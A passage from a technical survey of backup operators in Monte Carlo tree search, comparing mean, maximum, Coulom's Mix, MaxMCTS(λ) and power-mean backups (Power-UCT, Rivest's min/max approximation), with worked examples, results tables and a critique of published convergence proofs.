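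With this bonus, the error after n simulations is at most a fraction of the error in the leaf values plus a term of order 1/√n. The second term reflects the extra exploration. The search keeps trying an inferior action until t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) falls below its gap, so the number of visits to that action is proportional to √n instead of ln n. At a million simulations, √n is 1,000 and ln n is about 14. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a bonus proportional to t^(1/2)/s, which also gives inferior actions on the order of √n visits.

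The original analysis of the polynomial bonus covers deterministic transitions. Cömer and colleagues extended it to random transitions in 2025, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

### Coulom's comparison in Go

In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, published the same year as UCT, Coulom (2006) measured the errors of several backups directly. His program Crazy Stone played 9 × 9 Go and won the gold medal for that board size at the 11th Computer Olympiad. It valued each simulation by its final score in points, and each position from the viewpoint of the player to move.

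Coulom compared the mean and the maximum with two other operators:

- The robust maximum returns the value of the move with the most simulations. This is usually the best-looking move too, but a move with a few lucky games cannot determine the result.
- "Mix" combines the robust maximum with the mean.

He sampled 1,500 positions from games that the program had played against itself and searched each for 524,288 simulations. The error of an operator after S simulations was its value minus a reference value, which came from the same search after 2S simulations using Mix. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points, with the average error in brackets:

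| Simulations | Maximum | Robust maximum | Mean | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 41.70 (+37.00) | 39.60 (+35.30) | 6.44 (−3.32) | 5.29 (−1.43) |
| 256 | 25.00 (+22.00) | 23.60 (+20.90) | 7.17 (−4.78) | 4.72 (−1.89) |
| 512 | 14.90 (+12.70) | 13.90 (+11.90) | 7.56 (−5.84) | 4.08 (−1.70) |
| 1,024 | 9.48 (+7.91) | 8.82 (+7.41) | 6.26 (−4.86) | 3.06 (+0.13) |
| 2,048 | 6.72 (+5.37) | 6.11 (+4.91) | 4.38 (−3.15) | 2.63 (+0.77) |
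| 4,096 | 4.48 (+3.33) | 3.94 (+2.91) | 2.84 (−1.55) | 2.05 (+0.69) |
| 8,192 | 2.78 (+1.47) | 2.42 (+1.07) | 2.23 (−0.62) | 1.85 (+0.32) |
| 16,384 | 2.45 (+0.01) | 2.40 (−0.30) | 2.34 (−0.57) | 2.10 (−0.19) |
| 32,768 | 2.19 (+0.10) | 2.26 (−0.12) | 2.15 (−0.52) | 1.93 (−0.02) |
| 65,536 | 1.83 (+0.23) | 1.88 (+0.01) | 2.03 (−0.50) | 1.70 (+0.01) |
| 131,072 | 1.80 (+0.25) | 1.94 (+0.02) | 2.07 (−0.54) | 1.80 (−0.02) |
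| 262,144 | 1.49 (+0.25) | 1.51 (+0.07) | 1.85 (−0.58) | 1.39 (−0.02) |

After 128 simulations, the maximum was 37 points too high on average, on a board with only 81 points. The mean was more accurate up to 32,768 simulations, and the maximum was more accurate from 65,536 onwards. The mean's error grew at first, from −3.32 to −5.84 points, probably because the search had begun to find better moves while the mean was still based mostly on near-random games.

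From 8,192 simulations onwards, the mean stayed about half a point too low. Crazy Stone's search policy is a likely cause. The probability of picking a move depended on its chance of being better than the current best move, plus a small constant that ensured every move could be picked. The policy also capped the certainty of a node's value at the level that 500 simulations would give. Inferior moves therefore kept a roughly constant share of the visits, whereas under UCT their share would have gone to zero.

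Coulom designed Mix by trial and error, adjusting the formula so that the value after a given number of simulations matched the value after twice as many. Its core is

(n Q + w M) / (n + w)

where M is the node's mean, and Q and n are the value and visit count of the selected move. That move is normally the one with the highest value, but a more heavily searched move replaces it if that move's value is above the mean. The weight w is 162 for the first 1,296 simulations through the node and one eighth of the simulations after that. In the running example, A gets a weight of 60/222 and the result is 0.71, much closer to the mean of 0.68 than to the maximum of 0.8. The selected move's weight can rise to at most 8/9, so the mean never drops out completely.

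Mix had the lowest error at every simulation count, tying with the maximum at 131,072. But the reference values came from Mix, which favours it, and its constants suit one program on one board size. Coulom's matches against other programs tested Crazy Stone as a whole, and he reported none between versions with different backups. With the backup described here, Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program, and between 25% and 36% against GNU Go, depending on Crazy Stone's thinking time.

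### The maximum in planning with random outcomes

Keller and Helmert's Max-UCT algorithm changes only the backup at UCT's state nodes, from the mean to the maximum. At each action node, it still averages the current values of the states below, weighted by how often each outcome occurred.

It has been argued that the 2006 proof for UCT also covers Max-UCT, but that proof has a gap. A simpler argument avoids it. If the search tries every action infinitely often, the averages at the bottom of a finite tree converge, and so do the maxima over them and the averages one level up. The mean backup also needs the visits to concentrate on the best action.

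A planner that knows the transition probabilities doesn't have to estimate them from visit counts. Keller and Helmert's partial Bellman backup weights each outcome in the tree by its known probability and divides by the total probability of the outcomes found so far. If the search has found two outcomes, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and values 1 and 0, the action is worth 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 before adding its immediate reward. This assumes that the missing outcomes have the same average value as the known ones. The backup also lets the planner mark a state as solved once it has explored everything below it, and stop running simulations there.

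Keller and Helmert tested the planners on 80 problems from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, with two seconds per decision. They scored each planner from 0 (a minimal policy) to 1 (the best result on a problem). UCT and Max-UCT both averaged 0.86. Max-UCT was better in six of the eight problem families, with its largest gain in Crossing Traffic (0.96 against 0.85), where a plan needs a long sequence of correct actions. It was much worse in Navigation (0.66 against 0.81) and Recon (0.88 against 0.99). DP-UCT, which uses partial Bellman backups, averaged 0.90. UCT\*, which also ends each simulation as soon as it adds a new node, averaged 0.97.

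The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of using the mean or the maximum, because the planners also differed in whether they backed up initial heuristic values. The planners that maximise did better overall when they backed up these values, while UCT did better when it did not, so Keller and Helmert reported each in its better version. They attribute Max-UCT's poor result in Recon to inaccurate heuristic values there.

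Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, made the choice adjustable. In their MaxMCTS(λ), each simulation carries a value q back towards the root. At every state node on the way, the algorithm replaces q with

(1 − λ) maxₐ Q(s, a) + λ q

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary mean backup. At λ = 0 the node passes up its highest action value, whatever the simulation returned. Suppose a simulation tries action C in the running example and returns 0.2, leaving the estimates unchanged. The node then passes up 0.2 at λ = 1, 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 0.8 at λ = 0. Khandelwal and colleagues describe λ = 0 with UCT's selection rule as equivalent to Max-UCT. But action values in MaxMCTS average the maxima as they stood at each visit, while Max-UCT recalculates from the current ones, so old errors fade more slowly in MaxMCTS.

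Tests of MaxMCTS(λ) covered one problem from each of 12 planning domains, with 10,000 simulations per decision. With the best λ for each domain, it did significantly better than the mean in four. In Elevators the average reward rose from −109.67 to −83.95 at λ = 0, and in Triangle Tireworld from 40.78 to 65.94 at λ = 0.7. In Game of Life, Skill Teaching and SysAdmin, the mean was the best setting. The gains depend on tuning λ, since a badly chosen value often gave the worst result of all the methods.

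Most of these runs tried all actions equally often, to isolate the effect of the backup. This puts the mean at a disadvantage, because visits never concentrate on the best action. But Khandelwal and colleagues also tried UCT's selection rule in some domains. In Elevators, it didn't change the mean's result, and the maximum did much better than the mean under either rule.

A grid-world experiment suggests when the maximum helps. An agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid for a reward of 100, paying 1 per step and moving in an unintended direction 7.5% of the time. Khandelwal and colleagues then added barrier cells that ended the episode with a reward of 0. Average rewards were:

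| Barriers | λ = 1 (mean) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 74.1 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| 15 | −2.2 | 24.1 | 28.4 | 31.8 |

On the open grid, many paths lead to the goal, and averaging compares them more accurately than taking the maximum. With barriers, most simulations fail, and the failures outweigh the few successes in the average. Three barriers made the mean nearly useless here, although a search policy that favoured successful actions would have reduced the problem.

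### The best sample in classical planning

Classical planning has no random outcomes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, usually using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost. Lower values are better, so the minimum backup takes the place of the maximum backup. If the tree only passes heuristic values upwards, the minimum backup gives a node the lowest heuristic value among the leaves below it, and the mean backup gives it the average of those values.

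Schulte and Keller (2014), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning*, called averages "rather odd" for backing up values. One bad branch doesn't make a state worse, because the planner can avoid it. Dead ends are also a problem for averages because their estimated cost is infinite. Leaves with values of 3, 5, 4 and infinity have an infinite mean, even if a solution lies below one of the first three.

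Schulte and Keller compared the two backups on 520 problems. Their UCT planner counts the cost of the path so far, and their greedy planner ignores it. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Search enhancements | UCT, mean | UCT, minimum | Greedy, mean | Greedy, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 234 | 250 | 253 |
| Deferred evaluation | 239 | 269 | 334 | 308 |
| Deferred evaluation and preferred actions | 315 | 322 | 357 | 389 |

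The minimum did better than the mean in five of the six comparisons. The mean did better with deferred evaluation, which saves time by giving a new state its parent's heuristic value. This makes the values less accurate, which may explain why averaging helped. The mean no longer did better when the planner also gave priority to actions the heuristic had marked as promising.

UCB1's guarantees don't apply when the minimum is backed up, because its bonus measures the uncertainty of an average, not of the lowest of several samples. In *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning*, Asai and Wissow (2024) instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate a river's highest likely flood. It describes samples beyond a high threshold, rather than the averages of many samples that the central limit theorem describes. Under broad conditions, the samples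 beyond the threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

One form of that distribution has a finite endpoint. Asai and Wissow (2024) explain in *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search (Extended Abstract)* that this suits planning because some heuristics have an unknown lower limit. The full distribution is hard to fit, so they use a special case, the uniform distribution between two unknown limits. The maximum-likelihood estimates of those limits are the lowest and highest samples, and a tree can back up both exactly. Very high values, such as those of dead ends, fall outside the threshold, which justifies leaving them out.

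Their algorithm ranks actions by the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, minus an exploration bonus proportional to the distance between them. Suppose the leaves below one action have values of 3, 4 and 5 and those below another have 2, 7 and 9. Ranking by the minimum alone would favour the second action, but the midpoints are 4 and 5.5, which favour the first before the bonus is subtracted. The second action gets a larger bonus because its range is wider.

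With a budget of 10,000 nodes and a widely used heuristic called FF, this planner solved on average 23.4 more problems than the same search with a bandit that assumes normally distributed values, and 67.8 more than greedy best-first search, a standard method. Asai and Wissow also tested bandit algorithms whose objective is the single best reward, and these solved over 300 fewer problems than their planner. The results support the algorithm more than its assumption that heuristic values are independent and uniformly distributed, which is rough because neighbouring states have similar values and the search chooses which states to examine.

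### Backups in learned and language-model search

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, back up means. For each action, the tree stores the visit count N and the sum W of the neural network's evaluations of the positions reached through it, and the action's value is W/N. Moves in these games have no random outcomes, but the network's evaluations contain errors, and averaging reduces their effect.

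Tree search for language models has no single standard backup. Many methods from 2025 and 2026 use the tree to train a model, and they value a step in an answer by the results of the continuations below it. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum when transitions are deterministic and the mean when they are random. For a language model, a state is the question plus the text so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so transitions are deterministic and *OPTS-TTPO* uses the maximum.

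The method samples complete answers from the model, then looks for places where a new continuation is likely to do better than the existing one. It samples new continuations from the most promising places, up to three per tree when training language models. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward from any partial answer.

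The quantity that the method backs up is the advantage, which measures how much better a step turned out than the critic had predicted. For a step x followed by several sampled continuations c, it is

A(x) = δ(x) + γλ max_c A(c)

where δ(x) is the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction after the step, minus the prediction before it. The mean version replaces the maximum with the average. Here λ controls how far credit travels back, and the language-model experiments set it to 0.999.

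Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.25 at some point in an answer, and one of four continuations from there is correct. Without λ, the advantage is 0.75 for the correct continuation and −0.25 for each of the others. The maximum passes 0.75 back to the earlier tokens, while the mean passes back 0. With λ = 0.999, a token 500 places earlier still receives about 0.45 from the maximum. Training with the maximum therefore makes the opening of the answer more likely, even though the model fails three times out of four from there.

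Lu and colleagues defend using the maximum on the ground that the same tokens would earn the same reward again, so the correct continuation's success isn't due to luck in the environment. But the model doesn't yet choose that continuation reliably. The mean is closer to what the current model achieves from that point, and the maximum is closer to what it could achieve by always repeating its best attempt. Standard policy-gradient training requires an estimate of what the current model achieves, so using the maximum biases the training signal. Lu and colleagues bound this bias and accept it so that the model can learn sooner from rare successes.

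Lu and colleagues compared the two backups directly on control tasks and video games. On five simulated robots with deterministic physics, with ten runs per task, the full method with the maximum improved final rewards over PPO, a standard training algorithm, by an average of 18.7%. The version with the mean improved them by 8.0%. The maximum was better on all five robots, though Lu and colleagues had chosen the search settings using the maximum on two of them.

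Lu and colleagues also tested both backups on 57 Atari games, made random by sometimes repeating the previous action. Judged by rewards late in training, the mean did better in 22 games, the maximum did better in 18, and they tied in 17. Some differences were large. In Road Runner the maximum scored 33,341 and the mean 9,731, while in Yars' Revenge the mean scored 15,993 and the maximum 11,214. With three runs per game, 22 to 18 is weak evidence that randomness favours the mean, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

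Lu and colleagues trained four versions of the language model Qwen3 on mathematics problems, using only the maximum backup. Average accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points higher than with PPO at the same number of sampled answers, but this gain combines the effects of the search, the weighting of branches and the backup. They compared the maximum and the mean on the same language-model trees only to measure how much extra credit the maximum gives to earlier tokens, so they did not isolate the backup's effect on the language models' accuracy.

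## The power mean as a backup

The power mean uses a single formula to produce a value between the mean and the maximum, whereas Coulom's Mix and MaxMCTS(λ) blend two numbers. The power mean equals the mean when its order p is 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows.

### Definition and basic properties

Suppose the search has visited a state N times, has tried action a n(a) times, and has a non-negative estimate Q(a) of that action's value. The visit-weighted power mean of order p is

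V = [ Σₐ (n(a) / N) Q(a)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

In the running example with p = 2, squaring the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 gives 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04. Their average, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is 0.496, and its square root is 0.704. The power mean is 0.731 at p = 4 and 0.762 at p = 10, compared with 0.68 for the mean and 0.8 for the maximum.

The result rises with p because raising numbers to a power increases the large ones relative to the small ones. At p = 10, action A contributes 97% of the sum inside the brackets, although it had only 60% of the visits. Jensen's inequality proves that V never falls as p grows. If q is smaller than p, the function x^(p/q) is convex, so the average of Q^p is at least the p/q power of the average of Q^q. Taking the p-th root of both sides shows that the power mean with exponent p is at least the one with exponent q. The two means are equal only if all the actions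 tried have the same value.

Dam and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that the formula also works for p below 1. The power mean approaches the geometric mean (0.639 in the example) as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean (0.571) at p = −1, and approaches the minimum (0.2) as p goes to minus infinity. These orders aren't useful in a planner that maximises reward, because even the mean is usually too low.

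Multiplying every action value by a positive constant multiplies the power mean by the same constant. For p ≥ 1 and fixed visit shares, the power mean is also a non-expansion. By Minkowski's inequality, raising every action value by ε raises the power mean by at most ε. But visit shares change during a search, so non-expansion alone doesn't show that a tree search converges to the right answer.

### How quickly it approaches the maximum

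A simple lower bound shows how much the power mean helps. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so dropping every term except the best action's can only reduce it. If w is that action's share of the visits, then

V ≥ [ w (maxₐ Q(a))ᵖ ]^(1/p) = w^(1/p) · maxₐ Q(a)

The power mean also can't exceed the maximum. As p grows, w^(1/p) approaches 1, which leaves no room between the two limits. In the running example w is 0.6:

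| Order p | Lower bound | Power mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.704 |
| 4 | 0.704 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.796 | 0.796 |

The bound also gives the share of visits the best action must receive to guarantee a backed-up value within 5% of the maximum, whatever the other actions are worth. This share is 95% for the mean. For the power mean, it is 90% at p = 2, 81% at p = 4 and 60% at p = 10.

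With many actions, the search takes a long time to reach these shares. Suppose it has tried 200 actions equally often, and one is worth 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.005, and the power mean is 0.17 at p = 3 and 0.59 at p = 10. Even a fairly high order gives a value well below the maximum until the visits begin to concentrate on the best action.

Late in a search, when inferior actions have only a small share δ of the visits, the bound leaves a shortfall of at most about δ/p times the maximum. For the mean the limit is δ times the maximum. A higher order therefore divides the worst-case shortfall by p but doesn't make it shrink at a faster rate. The next table uses the visit counts that UCT would produce in the running example if the action values were exact. It gives the distance of each backup below the true value of 0.8:

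| Simulations | Mean | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

At p = 10, the backup is more accurate after 100 simulations than the mean is after several hundred. At p = 2, the gain is modest and comes mostly from reducing the effect of the worst action, C. Once A has nearly all the visits, moving from the mean to p = 2 removes about 38% of the shortfall caused by C, but only about 13% of the shortfall caused by B, because B's value is closer to A's.

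### Power-UCT

Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, put this backup into UCT and called the result Power-UCT. Each simulation starts at the root and goes through these steps:

1. At the current state s, the program picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / n(s, a)). This is UCT's selection rule.
2. The simulator returns a reward r and a next state s′.
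3. If the program has already expanded s′, it returns to step 1 from there. Otherwise it expands s′ and estimates its value with a rollout, which stops once discounting has made further rewards negligible.
4. On the way back up, the program adds one to n(s, a) and recalculates the action's value from all the rewards received and the current values of the next states:

   Q(s, a) = [ Σ r + γ Σₛ′ N(s′) V(s′) ] / n(s, a)

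5. It adds one to N(s) and recalculates the state's value:

   V(s) = [ Σₐ (n(s, a) / N(s)) Q(s, a)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

When time runs out, the program recommends the root action with the highest Q.

The algorithm differs from UCT only in step 5, where UCT uses V(s) = Σₐ (n(s, a) / N(s)) Q(s, a). Step 4 still averages over chance outcomes. Dam and colleagues made the same change to POMCP, a version of UCT for problems in which the agent observes only part of the state. Each node in POMCP stands for a history of actions and observations instead of a state.

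The order p has no effect on decisions in a tree with only one level of actions, because the selection rule and the final recommendation use Q and the visit counts. V(s) matters only when it enters the value of an action one level up. In the earlier case, an action at the parent leads to the running example's node, with γ = 0.9, and a rival action is worth 0.65. The first action's value is 0.634 at p = 2, 0.657 at p = 4 and 0.686 at p = 10, so it ranks below the rival at p = 2 and above it at p = 4 and p = 10, with the same simulations in every case.

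Later algorithms keep the power mean at state nodes but update Q differently. Stochastic-Power-UCT (Dam et al., 2024) averages r + γV(s′) over all visits, using the value V(s′) had at each visit. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) uses the same kind of running average. Power-UCT's step 4 applies the latest V(s′) to all past visits, so old errors below an action fade faster than in the later algorithms. Max-UCT and MaxMCTS(λ) differ in the same way.

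Dam's 2025 algorithm, Stochastic-Power-HOOT, handles continuous actions, such as how hard a robot pushes. At each state it divides the range of possible actions into two regions, then divides the promising regions again, so it tries more actions where rewards look high. Each region's score is an ordinary average plus exploration bonuses. The power mean then combines the values of the actions tried into the state's value.

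### The bias of the power mean

Power-UCT's inventors left the bias and variance of the estimator to future work, but a short calculation gives most of the bias. Let μ be the visit-weighted mean of the action values and v their visit-weighted variance. If an action's value is μ + d, then to second order

(μ + d)ᵖ ≈ μᵖ [ 1 + p d/μ + p(p − 1) d² / (2μ²) ]

Averaging over the actions removes the middle term, because the deviations d average to zero, and turns d² into v. Taking the p-th root then divides the last term by p, which leaves

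V ≈ μ + (p − 1) v / (2μ)

In the running example, v is 0.0336. At p = 2 the approximation gives 0.705, close to the exact value of 0.704. At p = 10 it gives 0.902, which can't be right because it is above the maximum. The approximation works only when p times the spread of the values is small compared with their mean.

The second term raises the value above the mean in proportion to the variance of the estimates, whether that variance comes from real differences between actions or from noise. Real differences make the mean too low, so the increase they cause is a correction, but the increase caused by noise introduces an error.

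Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, the search has tried them equally often, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The average variance between the two estimates is 0.005, all of it noise. At p = 2 the bias is therefore about 0.005 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.005, against 0.056 for the maximum. The table adds cases in which the second action is worse, assuming normally distributed errors:

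| Value of the second action | Mean | p = 2 | p = 10 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.005 | +0.030 | +0.056 |
| 0.4 | −0.050 | −0.042 | −0.008 | +0.020 |
| 0.3 | −0.100 | −0.082 | −0.026 | +0.005 |

No fixed order is unbiased in every case. Only p = 1 is unbiased when the actions are equally good and the estimates are noisy, and only the maximum is unbiased when the actions differ and the estimates are exact. In cases between these two, an intermediate order does best, as p = 10 does in the middle row.

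More samples quickly reduce the part of the power mean's bias that comes from noise. When the noise is small, this part is proportional to the variance of the errors, while the maximum's bias for equally good actions is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. In the first row, halving the error to 0.05 cuts the bias at p = 2 to a quarter, about 0.001, but only halves the maximum's bias, to 0.028.

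The power mean can also rise only so far above the mean. Dam and colleagues use a classical inequality that gives the limit for values within a known positive range. For values between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.25 at p = 2 and about 0.70 at p = 10. At p = 2, the difference reaches this limit when a quarter of the visits went to an action with an estimated value of 1 and the rest to actions with an estimated value of 0, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a power mean of 0.5. The power mean then closes a third of the mean's shortfall of 0.75 if the estimate of 1 is accurate, but wrongly doubles the node's value if that estimate came from a lucky streak.

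### The power mean as a best fit

The ordinary mean is the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the action values. The power mean solves a similar problem with a different measure of distance, as Dam and colleagues show using a result on "entropic means" from 1989. Among all positive numbers x, the power mean minimises

Σₐ w(a) Q(a) f( x / Q(a) ), where f(t) = (t^(1−p) − p) / (p(p − 1)) + t/p

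and w(a) is the action's share of the visits. The function f is zero when x equals Q(a) and positive otherwise. At p = 2, each term simplifies to w(a) (x − Q(a))² / (2x). This is the usual squared distance divided by 2x, and the division makes low values of x more costly. The best fit therefore lies above the ordinary mean.

The function f belongs to a family called α-divergences, with α = 1 − p. The 2022 paper derives softmax planners from the same family and presents α as a single parameter that yields the different methods. But adjusting α alone can't turn Power-UCT into one of the softmax planners. In the power mean, α sets the distance between a state's value and the values of its actions, while in the softmax planners it sets a penalty on the agent's action probabilities. The values of α don't overlap either, since power means of order 1 or more have α ≤ 0 and the paper's softmax planners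 use α = 1 or 2.

*Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* (Dam, Stenger and colleagues, 2023) extends the best-fit idea to uncertain values. Its planner stores a normal distribution at each node instead of a single number. A state's distribution is a barycentre of its actions' distributions, meaning the distribution with the smallest weighted total distance to them. With a suitable distance, this backup is closely connected to the power mean. It also carries the uncertainty up to the root.

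### Dependence on the zero point

The power mean needs non-negative values. With p = 2, squaring discards the sign, so an action worth −0.8 counts as much as one worth 0.8. If the search has tried two actions worth −0.8 and 0.2 equally often, the formula returns 0.58, which is higher than either value. For most fractional p, raising a negative value to the power p doesn't give a real number.

Adding a constant to every value solves this problem but changes the result. If the action values in the running example are 10.8, 10.6 and 10.2, the power mean at p = 2 is 10.682. Subtracting the 10 leaves 0.682, whereas the original values gave 0.704. The mean and the maximum would still be 0.68 and 0.8. In the bias formula, the shift leaves the variance v unchanged but raises μ in the denominator from 0.68 to 10.68, which nearly eliminates the correction. The order p would have to be about 19 to give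 0.704 again.

Moving the zero point in the other direction has the opposite effect. If the planner subtracts 0.2 from every value, so that the worst action is worth 0, applies p = 2 and adds the 0.2 back, the result is 0.714. The effect of an order of 2 therefore depends on which outcome is assigned the value zero.

In some problems the choice of zero is natural. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, a value of zero means certain failure. In other problems the choice is arbitrary, and adding a constant to every reward can make the same p behave differently at different depths. If a designer adds 1 to every reward, with γ = 0.99, the value of a state with 50 steps left rises by about 39.5 and that of a state with two steps left rises by 1.99. With p = 10 and the running example's original action values, the power mean would be 0.762 in both states without the added reward. With it,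 the result after subtracting the added amount is 0.684 in the first state and 0.721 in the second. Near the root of a deep tree, the planner therefore backs up almost the plain mean.

### Rescaling rewards and choosing p

Dam's 2025 algorithm replaces each reward r with

max(0.01, (r + offset) × scaling)

which keeps all rewards strictly positive. Strictly, orders of 1 or more also allow zeros. Dam describes the transformation as preserving the optimal policy. That is true if no reward falls below the floor of 0.01 and every episode has the same length. If an agent pays 1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to each reward would pay it 1 for every step it delays, so it would do better to stay away.

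For two partially observable problems, Dam and colleagues scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 during planning. One was Pocman, a maze game in which the agent loses 1 per step and 100 for dying, and gains 10 for a food pellet and 25 for catching a ghost. If the scaling is linear and maps −100 to 0 and 25 to 1, an uneventful step earns 0.79 and a pellet 0.88. Most of a state's value then comes from a constant reward for staying alive. This may help explain why Dam and colleagues used orders of 10 and 30 in Pocman but 2.2 in FrozenLake, a grid world with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

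The value of p was chosen by raising it until performance began to fall. UCT is the case p = 1, so apart from random variation, a search over p that includes 1 can't make the algorithm look worse than UCT with the same exploration constant. If the same runs are used both to choose p and to report the result, the search can make the algorithm look better by chance, which is another form of the optimizer's curse.

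Dam instead used p = 2 on five simple control tasks and varied the order only for two simulated robots and a sensitivity test. He suggests that the search stays unfocused if the order is too low and commits to early estimates if it is too high. The bias table also suggests that the best order depends on how accurate the estimates are, which changes as the search goes on. The Power-UCT paper lists a method for adapting p as future work.

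### Rivest's min/max approximation

Rivest introduced generalised means to game-tree search three decades before Power-UCT, first in a 1986 MIT memo and then in a journal article, *Game Tree Searching by Min / Max Approximation* (Rivest, 1988). He wanted a way to decide which position a game program should examine next. He considered two-player games in which one player, Max, picks the move with the highest value and the other, Min, picks the move with the lowest.

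An ordinary maximum is little help in this decision, because it depends only on the best move. A small change in any other move's value has no effect on it. Rivest replaced the maximum with an unweighted power mean of order p, and the minimum with one of order −p. For n moves with values a₁, …, aₙ and power mean M, the effect of a small change in aᵢ is

∂M/∂aᵢ = (1/n) (aᵢ / M)^(p−1)

With values of 10, 21, 29 and 32 and p = 32, the power mean is 30.7. Its sensitivity to the best move's value is about 0.90, to the second-best about 0.04, and to the others close to zero. Multiplying the sensitivities along the path from the root to a leaf gives the effect of the leaf's value on the root's value, and the program expands the leaf with the largest effect. In practice, it gives each move a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its sensitivity and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty.

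Suppose Max can move to a position worth 2, or to one where Min will choose between 10 and 12. With p = 10, the total penalties are about 15 for the leaf worth 2, 2.2 for the leaf worth 12 and 0.2 for the leaf worth 10. The program expands the leaf worth 10 first because it lies on the line of best play for both sides. As the tree below that leaf grows, each new leaf in it has less influence on the root, and the search eventually moves to the leaf worth 12.

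Rivest interpreted p as the designer's confidence in the program's evaluation of positions. A higher p produces deeper, narrower trees. He also noted that values must be positive, and that adding a constant to all of them leaves the game unchanged. The constant does change the search, because the penalties depend on ratios. On the scale he used for Connect-Four, a neutral position has the value 512. The logarithms of 562 and 512 differ by 0.093. Adding 5,000 to both reduces the difference to 0.009, so the program would explore the weaker move much sooner.

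The program that Rivest tested stored ordinary minimax values, because calculating powers and roots was slow, and used the power mean approximation only to choose leaves. The penalty for a move was 0.05 plus the difference between the logarithms of its value and the best move's value. For a position with seven moves, this corresponds to a power mean of order about 40. Performance was sensitive to the constant 0.05, which came from preliminary tests.

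Rivest's method played against the standard method, minimax search with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result. In 490 games with equal numbers of calls to the program's move routine, Rivest's method won 249, lost 190 and drew 51. In another 490 games with equal computing time, it won 186, lost 239 and drew 65, because it made about 800 calls per second to alpha-beta's 3,500. These results are evidence about choosing which leaf to expand, but they don't show how well the power mean works as a backup.

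Rivest suggested that backing up the power mean itself might improve play. At p = 10, a position with moves worth 35 and 40 gets a value of 38.2, while one with moves worth 30 and 40 gets 37.5. The maximum is 40 for both. If the evaluations are uncertain, a good second move is useful in case the first turns out to be worse than it looked. But with an unweighted mean of fixed order, the second move would keep affecting the value however long the search ran. In Power-UCT, its effect fades as the visits concentrate on the best action.

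## What has been proved about power-mean search

The first convergence proof for Power-UCT relied on an assumption that doesn't hold in a tree, and later work replaced it.

### The 2020 theorem

When Dam and colleagues published Power-UCT in 2020, they adapted the 2006 proof for UCT by replacing the average with a power mean. They considered a tree of depth D with K actions per state and payoffs between 0 and 1. After n simulations, they bound the bias of the root's value by a constant times

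K D (log n / n)^(1/p) + K^D (1/n)^(1/p).

The bound gets weaker as the order p grows. The table compares the bound's main factor at 10,000 simulations with the shortfall calculated earlier for the running example. The bound contains unknown constants, so the two can be compared only by the direction in which they change as p grows.

| Order p | (log n / n)^(1/p) | Shortfall in the running example |
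|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

The bound increases with p, even though the power mean underestimates the best action's value by less as p grows. The proof raises log n / n, which reflects the share of visits that go to inferior actions, to the power 1/p. This makes the bound looser than necessary for underestimation, because a power mean of order 1 or more is never below the ordinary mean and so can't underestimate the best action's value by more than the mean does.

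In their 2024 paper, Dam and colleagues call the 2020 analysis incomplete because, like the 2006 proof, it assumes exponential concentration. It also focuses on deterministic environments.

The theorems have other problems as stated. The proof assumes that errors in the action values shrink like 1/√n, but concludes only that errors in their power mean shrink like n^(−1/(2p)), which is n^(−1/4) at p = 2. That rate is too slow to serve as the assumption one level up, so the argument can't simply be repeated towards the root.

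A supporting theorem also states that the power mean of independent rewards concentrates around their ordinary mean, but this is false in general. If each reward is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the ordinary mean is 0.5, but the power mean at p = 2 approaches √0.41 ≈ 0.64 as the number of rewards grows. Power-UCT avoids this particular error because it averages an action's returns before raising anything to a power.

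### Polynomial concentration

The 2024 proof for Stochastic-Power-UCT starts from a weaker assumption, similar to the one that Shah and colleagues used for the mean. An estimate V̂ₙ of a value V, based on n visits, concentrates at rate (α, β) if there is a constant c such that

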